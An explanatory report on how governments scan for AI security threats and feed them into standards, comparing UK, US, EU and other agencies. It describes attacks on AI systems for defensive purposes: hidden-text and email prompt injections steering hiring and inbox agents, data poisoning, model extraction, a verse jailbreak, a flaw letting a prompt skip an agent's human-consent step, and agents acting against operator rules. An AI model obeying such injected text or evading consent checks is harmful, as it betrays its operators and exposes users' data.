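# Government horizon scanning for AI security threats and how it informs standards

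## What AI security horizon scanning is and why standards depend on it

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of new technologies, trends or threats. Governments use it in fields such as health, agriculture and biosecurity, and some now apply it to the security of artificial intelligence (AI). An agency that scans for AI security threats looks for new kinds of attacks on AI systems while those attacks are still laboratory demonstrations or isolated incidents. Each piece of evidence it finds, such as a research paper, a test result or an incident report, is a signal that may or may not point to a new threat.

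The findings matter to those who write technical standards, which are agreed documents on how organisations should build and run a system. Standards bodies such as ETSI (the European Telecommunications Standards Institute) and ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) usually take years to agree on a standard. If the drafters learn of an attack only when it has become common, their standard will come out long after the first attacks.

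### Scanning, foresight and threat intelligence

Practitioners do not agree on what horizon scanning is. *The ten commandments of horizon scanning* (2018), a post on the UK government's foresight blog, advises readers to expect no common understanding of the term and to define their own. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020) quotes a widely usable definition from a 2015 European Commission project: "the systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments". Those signs can be faint, and they can include fringe ideas that contradict what most experts assume. The search may be completely open or limited to one field, as it mostly is in AI security, and scanners use a set of criteria to decide what to keep.

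Scanning produces information, often just a list. Foresight is the wider process that interprets the list and turns it into priorities and decisions. Cuhls defines it as "the systematic debate of complex futures" and insists on the word debate, because people with different knowledge and interests have to argue about what the signals mean. The distinction matters more as organisations automate their scanning. Some practitioners fear that decision-makers will mistake automated search results for predictions and skip the rest of the foresight process. Cuhls thinks that would be a mistake, since scanning results are too vague to act on until someone works out what they imply for a particular organisation.

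Cuhls describes a foresight cycle of four phases, which a European Commission expert group had adopted as its standard model. An invented case from AI security shows how they fit together:

1. Gathering (Cuhls's term is "strategic intelligence"). An analyst comes across three papers in which researchers steer AI assistants with text hidden in web pages.
2. Sense-making. Specialists ask whether the trick works outside the laboratory, which products it would affect, and whether it falls within the agency's responsibilities.
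3. Selecting priorities. The agency compares this threat with the others on its list and decides whether it deserves scarce staff time.
4. Implementation. Officials prepare the decision that follows, for instance a proposal to a standards body for a new requirement.

Horizon scanning supplies most of the first phase and feeds into the second. In *Technology Trends and Horizon-Scanning Report 1*, Joinson, Ryan and colleagues (2026) used the same four phases to guide a British exercise on the future of cybersecurity. Their desk research produced a list of more than 80 technologies. They merged some entries, dropped those with no obvious bearing on cybersecurity and kept a watch list for those that seemed too distant, which left 63. Even this early filtering involved judgement, and the researchers discussed the list with government officials before finalising it.

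Cuhls concedes that nobody has shown that countries which follow the model do foresight more successfully, and most real exercises leave out part of the cycle. The model is better used to find where a given exercise is incomplete. For standards, the gap is likely to be in the fourth phase, because an agency can publish an excellent list of threats that no drafting committee ever uses.

Threat intelligence, unlike horizon scanning, is information about what attackers are doing now, including who they are, what tools they use and whom they target. For example, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents (AI systems that use tools and take actions on their own to reach a goal). A threat assessment is an agency's written judgement of how a threat will develop, usually with stated probabilities,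 and it draws on both scanning and intelligence. In practice the categories overlap, because a report of one unusual attack today can also be the first sign of a type of attack that becomes common next year.

### "Super Intelligence" in US documents

People who follow this work in the United States will encounter a new term for AI. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. As the attorney Dickey explained in *AI by any other name*, the order keeps the definition of AI in federal law, applies it to the new term, and does not require agencies to rewrite older documents.

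The result can mislead, because elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability. The legal definition is much broader and covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, so a federal document on "SI security" may concern an ordinary spam filter. Usage is also inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of several departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

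The change appears in document titles and office names. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes much of the US's technical guidance, released a draft in November titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Its AI centre, which older documents call the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

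### How attackers target AI systems

An AI-enabled attack uses AI as a tool, while an attack on an AI system targets the AI itself. If a criminal has a chatbot write a convincing email to trick a hospital's staff, the attack is AI-enabled. If the criminal manipulates the hospital's own chatbot into revealing patient records, the attack is on an AI system. An attacker can do both at once, for example by using one model to search for weaknesses in another. The distinction matters to standards because every organisation with a computer network has to defend against AI-enabled attacks, while defending an AI system is the responsibility of whoever builds or runs it.

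Some harms involve no attacker. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists cyberattacks on AI systems separately from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. These can look alike from the outside, and an investigator may need time to establish which has occurred.

Different types of attack target AI systems at different points in their life. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a model already in use misreads it. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign might cause a car's vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign, although a human driver would still recognize it as a stop sign.

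In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data from which a model learns, so that the model later misbehaves. Suppose an email company retrains its spam filter on its users' feedback. A fraudster could open hundreds of accounts, mark every message that contains a certain phrase as "not spam", and then put that phrase in fraudulent emails. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

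Prompt injection works because language models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. An attacker writes text that the model follows as though it were an instruction from its operator. The attacker can type this text into the system (direct injection) or hide it in something the model will read (indirect injection). For example, a job applicant could add "rank this candidate first" in white letters on a white page, and an AI system that sorts applications might follow the instruction.

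An extraction attack can be used to copy a model or to learn about its training data. A competitor could send a very large number of questions to a paid model, record the answers and train a cheap imitation on them. The UK Code names two attacks on training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the data. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs features of the data from the model's behaviour.

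Prompt injection can do more harm when it hijacks an AI agent than when it hijacks a chatbot, because an agent can take actions as well as give bad answers. If an agent manages a company's inbox, an attacker can email it an instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, and the agent may do so using the access rights its owner gave it. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as places where such instructions can sit, so an agent that reads more widely gives attackers more ways in. NIST has shifted its attention accordingly, and the draft catalogue of attacks it released in November, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2026), concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them.

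US agencies have a separate name for incidents that, unlike hijacking, involve no attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and the two main federal cybersecurity agencies, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions against its operator's rules without being directed to by the operator or an adversary.

### Why patching is often not enough

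A security flaw in ordinary software is usually in its code, so a programmer can correct the faulty lines and send out a patch that stops the attack. AI systems also run on ordinary software, and patches fix that part of them. But evasion, poisoning and prompt injection exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in how a system learns or processes its inputs. A model's behaviour arises from millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, so there is no faulty line to correct. A developer can train a model to refuse one malicious prompt, but an attacker can reword it. Deleting a poisoned record from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so the developer may have to train the model again.

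Part of this argument now has mathematical support. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) proved that no fixed, finite set of guardrails can hold against every prompt that an adaptive attacker might write. The proof uses the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which established that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It establishes little about how long an attacker needs to find a successful prompt, and good guardrails can make the search slower and require more resources. According to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, NIST holds that developers can still harden their systems, but should replace the "one and done" model of security with continual monitoring and updating.

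British officials had reached a similar view on practical grounds. The UK government's Code states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their owners apply. It requires developers who find a threat they cannot resolve to inform the organisations running the system, which must then inform users.

Much of the defence therefore has to come from controls around the model, which are specific safeguards that an organisation can put in place and check. Under the Code, an AI system should have only the permissions it needs on other systems, which limits what a hijacked agent can do. Developers who offer access to a model over the internet have to protect that connection, for example by capping the rate of queries, which slows extraction. They must also record where public training data came from, so they can check whether they used a source that is later reported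 as poisoned. None of these measures fixes the underlying weakness, but they suit a standard because one company can ask them of another and an auditor can verify them.

### What kinds of standard there are

A security standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements for protecting a system, precisely enough that someone can check whether an organisation meets them. Much of that precision depends on wording, with "shall" marking a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the UK Code, developers *shall* document how they obtained public training data, and the record *should* include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection.

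People often use "standard" for documents that differ in how binding they are. A voluntary guideline or code is the quickest to produce, because a government or agency can write and publish it on its own authority. The word "shall" in such a document binds only those who choose to follow it. The UK Code is of this type, though the government published it with the stated aim of making it the basis for a global standard at ETSI.

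A Technical Specification is a standards body's own document. At ETSI, members of the responsible technical committee draft and approve it, which makes it the faster of ETSI's formal routes for setting requirements. A European Standard (EN) needs much wider agreement. National standards organisations across Europe comment and vote on the text, and if it passes, they must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. Companies can still choose whether to use it.

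A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission asks a European standards body to write in support of a particular EU law, such as the AI Act, and later cites in the EU's *Official Journal*. A company that follows the cited standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The company can comply in another way, but then has to demonstrate compliance without that presumption. The standard is therefore voluntary but hard to ignore in practice, and companies whose main aim is to satisfy the law may give little attention to a threat that its drafters left out.

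### The timing problem

Attack methods can change within months, but formal standards usually take years. The UK Code builds on guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023. The government consulted on a draft of the Code from May to August 2024 and published the final text on 31 January 2025. It took 14 months to get from one voluntary document to the next, before the standards work at ETSI.

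Horizon scanning lets committees start work on a standard earlier. Suppose that researchers publish a new attack, criminals start using it a year later, and a standard takes three years to develop. A committee that starts when the paper appears, rather than waiting for the first criminal use, will finish a year sooner but still two years after that use. This remaining gap is one reason why agencies also issue quick guidance while the formal work goes on.

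Starting early is also risky. When the paper appears, the committee has one laboratory result and no victims, and many such results never lead to a real attack. The committee may spend three years on a threat that fades, or specify a defence that attackers have learned to get around by the time the standard is published. Waiting brings better evidence but takes time, so the agencies that scan have to decide for each signal when they know enough to act.

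## Choosing which agencies scan and what each is responsible for

A government first has to decide which agency will judge when a signal deserves action. The work has five parts, which call for different skills and kinds of access. Suppose a university team reports that a few hundred altered documents in a training set can plant a hidden trigger in a language model. Someone has to collect the signal by reading the paper and recording it where colleagues will find it. Someone with enough computing power has to test whether the attack works on current models. An agency with secret sources may know whether a hostile state is already trying it, and can write a classified assessment. If nobody can yet detect the altered documents, whoever sets research priorities can direct money or attention to the problem. Someone also has to represent the country in standards bodies and propose a requirement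 there.

How a government can influence a standard depends on who can join the standards body. ETSI admits companies and government departments as members, so officials can submit a text and argue for it themselves. ISO's members are national standards organisations, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), neither of which is a government department. An official who wants to change an ISO standard must first persuade the industry experts on one of these organisations' committees.

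### The United Kingdom

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, so it can draw on secret reporting about attackers. It also advises the public and ordinary businesses. It therefore handles classified assessment and much of the signal collection, and publishes forecasts such as *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation that the government founded in November 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), does most of the technical testing. It has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Nearly all of this concerns harm that people might do with AI, or that AI might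 do by itself. None of the six areas is devoted to attacks on AI systems, although the institute does look for weaknesses in the safeguards that developers build into models.

That subject is more directly the responsibility of the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership of government, universities and companies. The government announced it in November 2024 with about £8 million of initial funding. The sum isn't strictly comparable with the institute's annual budget, but it suggests that Britain has spent much more on studying the harm AI can do than on studying attacks on AI systems.

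DSIT sets policy. It produced the voluntary Code of Practice and took it towards ETSI, which makes it the main link between the agencies that scan and the standards. However, the National Audit Office (2025) counted five public bodies responsible for cybersecurity, including DSIT. In October 2026 the government added more programmes, in a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented as partly about keeping the country safe. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) listed £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield.

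The institute sits inside a department but has its own channel to the top of government. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Two months later the institute's directors wrote an open letter to the Prime Minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Its position with companies is more awkward. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. The institute calls itself an independent technical partner to the AI laboratories, but relying on their cooperation gives it some reason not to embarrass them.

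### The United States

The US divides testing between an intelligence agency and CAISSI, the civilian AI centre at NIST. CAISSI's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of models that may pose risks to national security. The evaluations focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISSI also looks for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and represents US interests abroad.

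Its resources are small for such a long list. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in.

In June, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was too little for the centre's many duties and proposed $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody yet knew how much the work would cost. The committee also approved a bill that would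 have NIST run a voluntary programme to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws, which is more directly relevant to signal collection.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, opened an AI security centre in 2023. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* reported that it would bring together the NSA's scattered work on the subject. Now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, it covers national security systems and the companies that supply the military. It defines its task as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which corresponds roughly to poisoning, hijacking and extraction. Its mandate addresses attacks on AI more directly than the other American mandates do, but covers only part of the economy.

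The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. It can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, so it can require them to act on a finding without waiting for a standard.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, shifted responsibility towards the NSA. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. NIST's only stated role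 is that its director, acting for the Commerce Department, is one of the officials the others must consult. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted the extensive technical expertise at CAISI and elsewhere in NIST, and suggested that the new process might build on the centre's existing evaluations.

The same order creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury where companies and agencies coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. This approach suits ordinary software flaws better than prompt injection or data poisoning, which patches often can't fix.

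### The European Union

The EU's two main bodies are both civilian. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has had a permanent mandate since the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. Its tasks include studying emerging technologies, writing long-term analyses of cyber threats, advising on research priorities and promoting the use of standards. It also runs foresight exercises with outside experts.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them against attacks, protect them adequately and report serious incidents, and it allows the AI Office to evaluate the models itself. Testers in Britain and the US lack such legal powers and mostly depend on what companies volunteer.

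The EU is weak at classified assessment because national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and EU bodies see only the secret material that national agencies choose to share. ENISA's influence on standards is also indirect. A threat it identifies affects the AI Act's harmonised standards only when the Commission asks for them to cover it or a drafting committee takes it up.

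| Function | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting signals | NCSC, AI Security Institute, LASR | CISA, NSA, NIST | ENISA and national agencies |
| Technical testing | AI Security Institute | CAISSI (unclassified), NSA (classified) | AI Office |
| Classified assessment | NCSC, within GCHQ | NSA and other intelligence agencies | Member states |
| Research priorities | DSIT, AI Security Institute, LASR | White House science office, NIST, NSA | Commission, with advice from ENISA |
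| Standards bodies | DSIT and NCSC at ETSI; BSI at ISO | NIST and CAISSI staff; ANSI at ISO | Commission requests standards; national organisations vote on them |

### Ireland, Singapore and China

A small state can't afford a testing institute on the British scale, but it can publish a list of the research it needs. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre is a civilian body, separate from the British agency of the same name. Its *Research and Innovation Priorities* (2025) lists 11 areas where it wants more research, from election security to quantum-resistant encryption. The agency chose them through a formal process that involved consultation inside and outside government and used the findings of Ireland's national cyber risk assessment. It wants the list to guide researchers, inform funders and support policy, but it promises no money or partnership to anyone who takes up a question.

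Setting priorities this way takes few resources, but it has limits. The area on emerging technologies contains ten questions, including which technology will pose the greatest threat and what automated cyberattacks will mean. Only one, on the risks of building AI into critical public services, comes close to addressing attacks on AI systems. Most of the ten are also so broad that a researcher couldn't tell what would count as an answer. A standards committee would need a narrower question, such as whether a particular filter still stops hidden instructions after an attacker has studied it.

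Singapore assigns more of the work to one civilian agency. In October 2024, its Cyber Security Agency issued guidelines on securing AI systems and a companion guide of practical measures that it developed with industry and other experts.

China goes further and has a standards committee catalogue the risks. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The first version separated risks inherent in the technology, such as adversarial attacks and poisoned training data, from risks that arise when people use it, and matched both with technical and organisational countermeasures. People drafting standards can use these pairings directly. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the catalogue also includes bias and unreliable answers, and readers interested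 only in attacks have to pick out the relevant entries.

TC260 can quickly turn such work into requirements. It issued a technical document on the security of generative AI services in February 2024, and the corresponding national standard came out in April 2025. Much of the standard concerns content that the Chinese state considers unlawful, so this timeline is weak evidence of how fast the committee could deal with a new kind of attack.

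### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

Countries also share some of this work. The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have cooperated for decades. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint warning to business leaders. They expected the most advanced AI models to exceed what industry was prepared for and to transform both attack and defence within months.

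The agencies advised limiting system access and internet connections, patching faster, dealing with unsupported equipment, tightening identity checks and rehearsing for incidents. They admitted that none of this was new but argued that it had become urgent because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its first use in an attack.

The warning is almost entirely about AI-enabled attacks. It has no advice on prompt injection or data poisoning, and only a general sentence on the new vulnerabilities that will appear as AI systems evolve. It also gives no evidence or probabilities, so readers have to take the forecast on trust. A committee could cite it to justify starting work on a subject, but could turn little of it into requirements.

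Of the six signatories, all but CISA belong to signals intelligence agencies, so intelligence services largely shape what the public in these countries hears about AI and cybersecurity. Civilian bodies also cooperate. NIST, for example, lists joint work between its AI centre and the British institute.

### One owner or several

The main argument for a single owner is that when several agencies scan, each may leave a threat for another to handle. A testing institute may regard prompt injection as a weakness in a model's safeguards, while a cybersecurity agency treats it as a software problem and a ministry waits for one of them to recommend something. Each can reasonably assume that another has told the standards committee. No agency makes an obvious mistake, and the failure appears only years later, when a company finds that the standard has no requirement covering an attack it just suffered,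 or that two agencies have given it conflicting advice. American lawmakers expressed a broader version of this worry in August 2026, when they criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

Having several agencies, however, can keep the work going when one of them falters. If CAISI had been the only American body working on AI security, the loss of two directors in a year could have stalled the whole effort. The NSA and CISA still had their own staff, and the three bodies were able to publish joint guidance on AI incidents. Different agencies also see different evidence, and the case for acting is stronger when a laboratory test and an intelligence report independently point to the same attack.

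The US government has recently combined the two approaches, with fewer people overseeing many agencies. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would temporarily run the White House cyber office on top of his existing intelligence and AI duties. This could speed up coordination, but it weakens a check. The June order requires the NSA's director to consult the national cyber director before designating a model, and for now that would be Clayton, who also heads the intelligence community to which the NSA belongs.

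A government can have several agencies scan for threats and make one of them responsible for getting those threats to standards committees. That agency would record which committee received each threat and what the committee did with it. In Britain, DSIT comes fairly close to this role through its work on the Code.

### An intelligence agency or a civilian one

An intelligence agency can know things that reading and laboratory work would not reveal, such as which techniques a hostile state is practising. Companies may also prefer to show unreleased models to people who are used to guarding secrets. Secrecy also protects the tests. If a government publishes the tasks it uses to measure a model's hacking skills, developers can train on them and attackers can learn which methods work. The AI Security Institute, though mostly civilian, also withholds some of its methods and research aims because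 they are sensitive.

The drawback is that an intelligence agency often can't share its evidence with the people who write standards. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign intelligence service is planting poisoned code examples on a public website. An American delegate to a standards committee could propose requiring developers to check code from such sites before they train on it. The other members, who include foreign companies, will ask why this threat justifies the expense. The delegate can't reveal the intercepted message, so the committee may well drop the proposal or change "shall" to "should", which would make the check a recommendation instead of a requirement.

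To reduce the damage, intelligence analysts can write a second version of a report that omits the sources, for people without clearance. A civilian laboratory can also reproduce the attack on an openly available model and publish the result. Committee members then have a technical fact they can check, but they still don't know how likely the attack is, which they may need to know to rank it against others.

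Signals intelligence agencies have a further conflict of interest. They defend their own country's systems but also break into foreign ones, so a weakness in a widely used AI model may be worth more to them if nobody fixes it. The British and American governments have internal procedures for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but a standards committee has no way of knowing which ones the agencies have kept secret.

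A civilian agency can publish, invite criticism and work with foreign universities, but that openness isn't guaranteed. In June 2026, Hsiao (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration had told NIST's AI centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. By November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please industry, while others thought closeness to the President could bring the centre more attention and money.

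The centre still publishes some work. Its November draft on evaluation is open for public comment until February 2027, and it has continued to publish about models from the Chinese company Z.ai. But public evidence about the leading American models has become scarce, and many of the organisations that need security standards are likely to use those models.

The rules for testing are also hard to find. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't released it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that officials had declined to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. A company that wanted to build similar tests would have little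 public material to work from.

How much secrecy hinders standards committees depends on what is classified. The NSA's classified benchmark measures how well models carry out attacks, and committees that write rules for protecting AI systems can do much of their work without the exact scores. Classifying a new method of hijacking AI agents would hinder them more, because they can't specify a safeguard against a method they have never seen.

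### Inside or outside the standards agency

NIST shows the advantage of keeping scanning and standards staff in one agency. A CAISI researcher who finds a new attack can take it to colleagues who write guidelines without negotiating a handover between departments, and those colleagues can say what they would need to turn it into a control. The researchers also learn which details matter to an auditor, such as whether an organisation can prove that it has applied a safeguard.

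People who write controls may look hardest for threats that fit the controls they already have. An attack with no known defence gives them nothing to require yet, though it may be the one that most needs attention. Budgets add to the problem, because a manager with a small staff will usually assign people to a published guideline with a deadline rather than to a faint sign of a new threat.

Winning trust abroad is another difficulty. CAISSI's mandate includes working with NIST to ensure American dominance of international standards and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so some delegates from other countries may wonder whether a US proposal answers a real threat or helps a US company. TC260 faces a similar problem because it works under Chinese state direction and both describes the risks and writes the rules for them.

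In Britain, the agencies that scan for threats are separate from the standards organisations. The AI Security Institute can investigate a threat without considering whether anyone could write a requirement for it, and BSI and ETSI members can judge evidence they did not produce. But work can stop when the institute hands over a finding. Its researchers have to persuade DSIT or the NCSC that the finding belongs in a standard, and an official there has to draft a proposal and attend committee meetings, often for years. If that official changes jobs, there may be no one left to argue for the finding.

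## Collecting research findings, vulnerability reports and incidents

Evidence of a new attack tends to reach an agency in a certain order. Researchers show that the attack works, then someone finds the weakness in a product and reports it. AI companies notice people trying it on their services, and eventually an organisation suffers an incident. Criminals sometimes use an attack before researchers have demonstrated it, so an agency has to watch all four sources.

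### Research papers

A research paper can describe an attack years before any criminal tries it, often in enough detail for others to repeat it. It is less useful for judging whether the attack would work on a commercial system, which may have filters and access limits that the test system lacked, or whether a criminal would find it worth the effort.

There are also far too many papers for officials to read, so the UK government has asked universities to survey them. In the 2026 review that DSIT commissioned, described in Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*, the team used data-driven techniques to find more than 9,100 peer-reviewed sources published since 2020, extract their main themes and measure the gaps. They identified five areas that need more work:

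- **Data integrity:** methods to verify formally that the data an AI system uses is authentic and unaltered.
- **Infrastructure:** how language models and agents change what it takes to make the systems underneath them secure by design.
- **End users:** the risks people run, or create, when they rely on false or malicious AI output.
- **Provenance:** how outside suppliers developed and trained the models that others build on.
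- **Disposal:** how to decommission an AI system safely.

The researchers also singled out AI agents as an emerging threat with significant research gaps, and expected more research as the use of agents spreads.

These gaps reflect how much attention researchers have paid to a topic, not how dangerous it is. Researchers may have neglected model disposal or decided that it matters little. The UK Code of Practice already has a principle on disposal, despite the limited research on it. The gap in data integrity looks more serious, because developers who can't verify their training data will continue to detect poisoning late or not at all.

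The review's search of peer-reviewed work will undercount the newest subjects, because peer review takes months and much AI security research first appears as preprints, blog posts and conference talks. This delay may explain some of the gap on agents.

Other British reviews made different trade-offs. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*, an earlier DSIT commission, covered about 18,000 publications and analysed more than 415 of them thoroughly. For *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, a review for the culture and digital ministry (DCMS), the University of Greenwich screened 14,561 academic records and kept 43. It also searched government reports, standards and industry guidance, which the Lancaster team left out. A small group can read 43 papers closely, but with such a strict filter it will miss topics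 that the filter's designers didn't think to include.

Reviews like these are too slow to catch individual attacks. An analyst who reads new papers each week can set most of them aside by asking whether the researchers attacked a system that people use, how much access they needed, and whether anyone has reproduced the result. A paper can wait if its attack requires control of the whole training process. If a paper shows that hidden text on a web page can steer a popular assistant, and the code is public, it should go to the testers that week.

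### Vulnerability disclosures

A vulnerability disclosure names a product, so the agency learns that a weakness exists outside the laboratory. Most disclosures about ordinary software end up in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which numbers each flaw so that vendors and defenders can refer to the same one. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains the list with CISA's backing. Hundreds of organisations can assign the numbers, and Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* explains that they differ over what counts as a vulnerability and which reports to handle first. A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts flaws by type.

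GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists an August 2026 flaw in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's set of software tools for AI agents. One of the tools runs Python code after asking a human for consent. In versions before 0.8.5, an attacker could write a prompt that made the agent skip the consent step, and could then run any code on the agent's host computer. Amazon assigned the CVE number, and CISA recorded no known exploitation. Users could remove the flaw by upgrading.

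CVE works well here because the mistake was in the code around the model. Suppose instead that a tester gets a chatbot to reveal customers' details by asking in verse. The provider may have changed the model several times under the same name, so nobody can say which versions have the flaw. The trick may work in 30 attempts out of 100. Retraining the model against that poem won't stop a reworded one, so there is no fixed release for users to upgrade to. Other companies' chatbots may well have the same weakness.

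Version matching can fail even for the ordinary software around models. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) cites llama.cpp, a program for running language models, which uses build numbers such as b7824 instead of conventional version numbers. A vulnerability scanner built for the conventional format may stop with an error, or give a wrong result about whether a copy is affected without any warning.

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from the chip and software company NVIDIA, proposes two tests for giving a model a CVE number: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a number to help users fix it. It argues that models almost never meet these tests, because a model that an attacker tricks is still turning inputs into outputs as it was trained to, and the application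 should have limited who could query it and what they could send. The paper allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately backdoored through poisoned data, because the altered file is a distinct object that users can identify and avoid.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports the opposite view from participants at a meeting on software supply chains, who said that AI is software, so people can create CVEs for AI products. The two views differ less than they seem to, because an "AI product" usually includes the application around the model. According to CVE Board minutes (2025), a CVE programme working group that drafted a playbook on the subject also located most problems in applications.

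NVIDIA is probably right about what CVE numbers are good for, but its answer leaves no obvious place to record weaknesses in models, which people scanning for AI security threats most need to follow. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, from a public database in Luxembourg, lists only 32 vulnerabilities under prompt injection. An analyst who relied on that count would think the problem rare. Volunteers built the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) to fill the gap, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found 40 public vulnerability entries in it, 13 from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none since.

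Sorting by type is also unreliable. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) found 135 CWE types among the flaws it collected in AI applications. The type "incorrect authorization" could cover both an application that skipped a required check by a model and one that let a model approve something only a human should approve. The types overlapped so much that the paper sorted the flaws again by how each failure happened.

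MITRE ATLAS catalogues methods of attack instead of flawed products, so its entries don't depend on product versions. It groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve, such as gaining access or stealing data, and adds case studies and possible defences. Prompt injection has an entry whether or not anyone can patch it. This makes ATLAS more useful than CVE for drafting general requirements, but a company can't use it to look up whether its own chatbot is vulnerable.

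#### Duplicates and fakes

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The ATLAS form has 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's has seven. A long form gives the recipient more information but discourages people from finishing it. Most forms ask only for the model's name, although developers told the team that they also need the version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, another product or a direct connection. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

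A flaw that affects many models causes particular trouble because recipients don't share reports by default and the finder has to contact each company separately. One discovery can therefore look like several. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send the same report to several developers and databases. It should reduce duplicates if recipients adopt it, but an agency will still receive reports through the old channels.

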